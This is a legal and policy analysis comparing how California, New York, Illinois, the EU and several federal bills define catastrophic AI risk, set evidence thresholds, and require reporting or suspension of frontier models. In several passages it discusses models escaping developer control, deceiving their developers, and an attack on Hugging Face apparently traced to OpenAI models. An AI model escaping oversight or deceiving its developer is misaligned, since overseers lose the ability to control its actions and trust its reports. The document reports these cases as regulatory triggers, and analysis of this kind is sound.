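California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

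New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that a model's escape must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The Assembly's text of the amended act has no such condition in its definition of catastrophic risk.)

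The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. The list of crimes in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes theft by false pretence. One enormous fraud by an unsupervised model could therefore count, but a million small frauds against different people probably would not, even if they cost more in total.

The definition also covers weapons more broadly than hacking. Expert help with a nerve agent counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal shuts down a power grid using a model as a tool, the attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition. This gap is odd because some of the strongest evidence of misuse concerns people who hack with a model's help.

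Neither New York nor Illinois defines "foreseeable" or "material". The words exclude dangers that nobody could have anticipated and risks too small to matter, but they don't set a minimum probability. A 3% chance of a million deaths is surely material, and a 1-in-100,000 chance might be too because the harm is so large, though a company could reasonably argue either way about the smaller risk. The definition therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement between experts and superforecasters about how likely a catastrophe is.

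All three states exclude information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form. In New York and Illinois, "elsewhere" means from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a general-purpose AI model. There, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same dangerous advice, so Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 would not help the company under this exclusion.

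The main duties apply even if nobody has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under California's law, they must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

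The companies choose their own thresholds, but they must then follow their frameworks. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company's promise to hold back a model that crosses a threshold can therefore become a legal duty. The company can still weaken the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

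The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The amended act has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Similarly, California dropped the restriction but kept the reporting duties after the veto of SB 1047.

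Those reporting duties are narrow. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. National Law Review describes a similar condition for loss of control in California. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have hurt anyone, so it would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified as a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company's lawyers could dispute.

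### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses a much broader definition. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

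The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes this definition more specific. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks that its model might pose, considering the model's abilities and likely uses. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other adequate way of complying with the act.

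The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The same article lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model under only the general condition that this is "necessary and appropriate". The article is therefore worded less strictly for the stronger measures, although EU law separately requires officials to act proportionately.

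### The federal order and bills

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary government access requires the least evidence because it forces nobody to do anything. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the American AI Security Act, would make government access compulsory and require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the agency would look for capabilities that "could" enable the listed harms, and officials would not first have to show that the model is likely to have them. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, so officials cannot block it indefinitely by delaying.

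The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan on 23 July, combines reporting duties with a power to stop a model. It largely copies the states' definition of catastrophic risk but makes two changes. It adds help with a "cyber weapon", which partly closes the gap for hackers who use a model as a tool. It also requires that help with a weapon be "not publicly available", where the states require it to be "expert-level". A developer might argue that its model's help is publicly available if a rival's free model offers the same help, although the bill's separate exclusion for public information rules out that comparison.

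The bill's incident reports cover more than the states' do, including theft of weights and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author cautions that they are not a lawyer, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face attack once it had good reason to believe its models were responsible.

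To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and longer suspensions require more evidence. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. A final order lasts 90 days, needs a written finding that states its factual basis, and can be renewed only with a new finding. At a hearing inside the department, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Courts can't review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

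"Imminent" may also require less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the *risk* to be present or close, even if the disaster is years away. If a model on sale today might help someone make a nerve agent in five years, the risk exists today. Courts usually avoid readings that give a word almost no effect, so a judge might require the disaster itself to be close. The sponsors could add a few words to make clear which reading they intend.

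Anthropic's draft is clearer on this point because the risk must be near-term, and a judge must agree before the government can block a model. Baker Botts reports that every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend models. The draft also requires outside evaluators to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms, because the law would apply to it and would make another suspension like the one in June 2026 harder. That is a reason to examine the draft closely, but a company with no such interest could also want a judge to check the evidence first.

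### The texts compared

| Text | Threats listed | How likely | What follows | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control | "Foreseeable and material" | Safety frameworks and reports | Developers apply their own published thresholds; the state must prove a violation |
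| EU AI Act and Code: developers' duties | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | Developers must judge the risks acceptable |
| EU AI Act: Commission's powers | Any systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" for reducing a risk; no set likelihood for withdrawal | Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | The Commission must justify its request |
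| Order of 2 June 2026 | No list that limits a company's freedom to release | None | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act: incident reports | Stolen weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, catastrophic harm | "Reasonable belief" that an incident occurred | Report within 72 hours | Developers report what they know |
| FRONTIER Act: suspension | The states' list, plus help with cyber weapons | "Imminent" | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | The Secretary, first to the department and later, if challenged, to a court |
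| Anthropic's draft: evaluators' urgent reports | "Enumerated" risks only | "Imminent" | Report within 72 hours | Outside evaluators |
| Anthropic's draft: blocking | Biological weapon, cyberattack, escape from control | Foreseeable and near-term | A court order halting the model | The Commerce Department, to a judge |
| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Serious cyber threats; help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Capabilities that "could" enable harm | Release waits 30 to 60 days and generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Developers open the model to the NSA |

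If legislators followed the argument that lighter duties need less evidence, powers to restrict would cover fewer dangers and require a higher probability of harm than duties to report. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern well. A developer must report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, but the Secretary may suspend a model only for an imminent danger that the Act lists.

Elsewhere the pattern is weaker. The states apply a short list of risks to duties that only produce information, probably because they adopted a definition suited to stronger measures. Anthropic's draft requires urgent reports from evaluators only for listed risks, the same limit it places on the power to block. An evaluator who found a serious unlisted danger would have no duty under that provision to report it within 72 hours. The EU applies its open definition both to duties that produce information and to stronger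 measures.

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill has a short list but weak probability words, even though it can delay a release. The words are weak because the bill delays every covered model before anyone has evidence about it, much as American law holds back a new chemical until the regulator has enough information. Stronger probability words appear where an official singles out one model as dangerous.

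Other federal bills depart further from this pattern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This bill requires the strongest evidence, since the harm must already have begun. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, without requiring a finding that any particular model is dangerous.

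### A capability that no list names

Suppose testers discover that a new model can work out a series of ordinary electricity trades that would make a regional power grid fail. A person would place the orders, so the model would not be acting alone, and the trades would not involve breaking into a computer, deceiving the public or making a weapon. The testers think the blackout could kill 200 people and cost $5 billion.

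Under the Illinois law, the harm is large enough but the pathway is not on the list, so the developer's framework need not cover the risk and the report published with the model need not mention it. If someone then caused the blackout, the developer would not have to report it either, because the 200 deaths would not result from stolen weights, a loss of control or a "catastrophic risk" as the act defines it. State officials could eventually propose a longer list, since they must recommend any changes to the act in yearly reports from 2029.

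The FRONTIER Act would produce nearly the same result. The Secretary might try to call the trading plan a "cyber weapon", but a judge would probably resist because the plan attacks no computer. Without a listed danger, the Secretary could not suspend the model under the bill. However, the bill is the exclusive means of restricting a model only when the ground is an imminent *catastrophic risk* as it defines the term, so officials could look for another emergency power. The short list of dangers, which is meant to limit officials, could therefore lead them to use a law with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending the model, so the danger might go unaddressed until Congress changed the law.

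In Europe, the developer would have to address the risk. The capability would probably be a systemic risk, even though it is not one of the four that the Code names, because a blackout threatens public safety and could affect several countries. A developer that had signed the Code would have to assess the risk and decide whether what remained of it was acceptable before going ahead. The Commission could also intervene.

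The European approach still depends on someone thinking to test electricity trading. A developer could miss the capability and argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A wide search also costs more and is harder to check than a fixed list, because officials have to judge whether the company looked hard enough. These objections are much weaker once testers have found the danger. Illinois could close the gap in its law with little added burden by requiring developers to report any capability that their own tests suggest could cause harm on the act's scale, however that harm would occur. The state would not need the power to block models for unlisted reasons.

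### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, counted at least 259 Democratic seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto by President Trump, who in September called fears that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

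Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible House vote in December. But by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

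The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. This difference matters less for incident reports than for other duties, since the July bill's reporting rules are broader than the states' in most respects.

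The FRONTIER Act also omits the expiry date that was in the discussion draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have ended its transparency and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Restoring the expiry date would partly address the worry that a duty based on uncertain evidence might never end.

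At the start of December, none of these federal bills had become law. Lawmakers were concentrating on limits to chip exports, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The FRONTIER Act and the Gottheimer-Lawler bill will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them in the next Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be one of its new members. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines.
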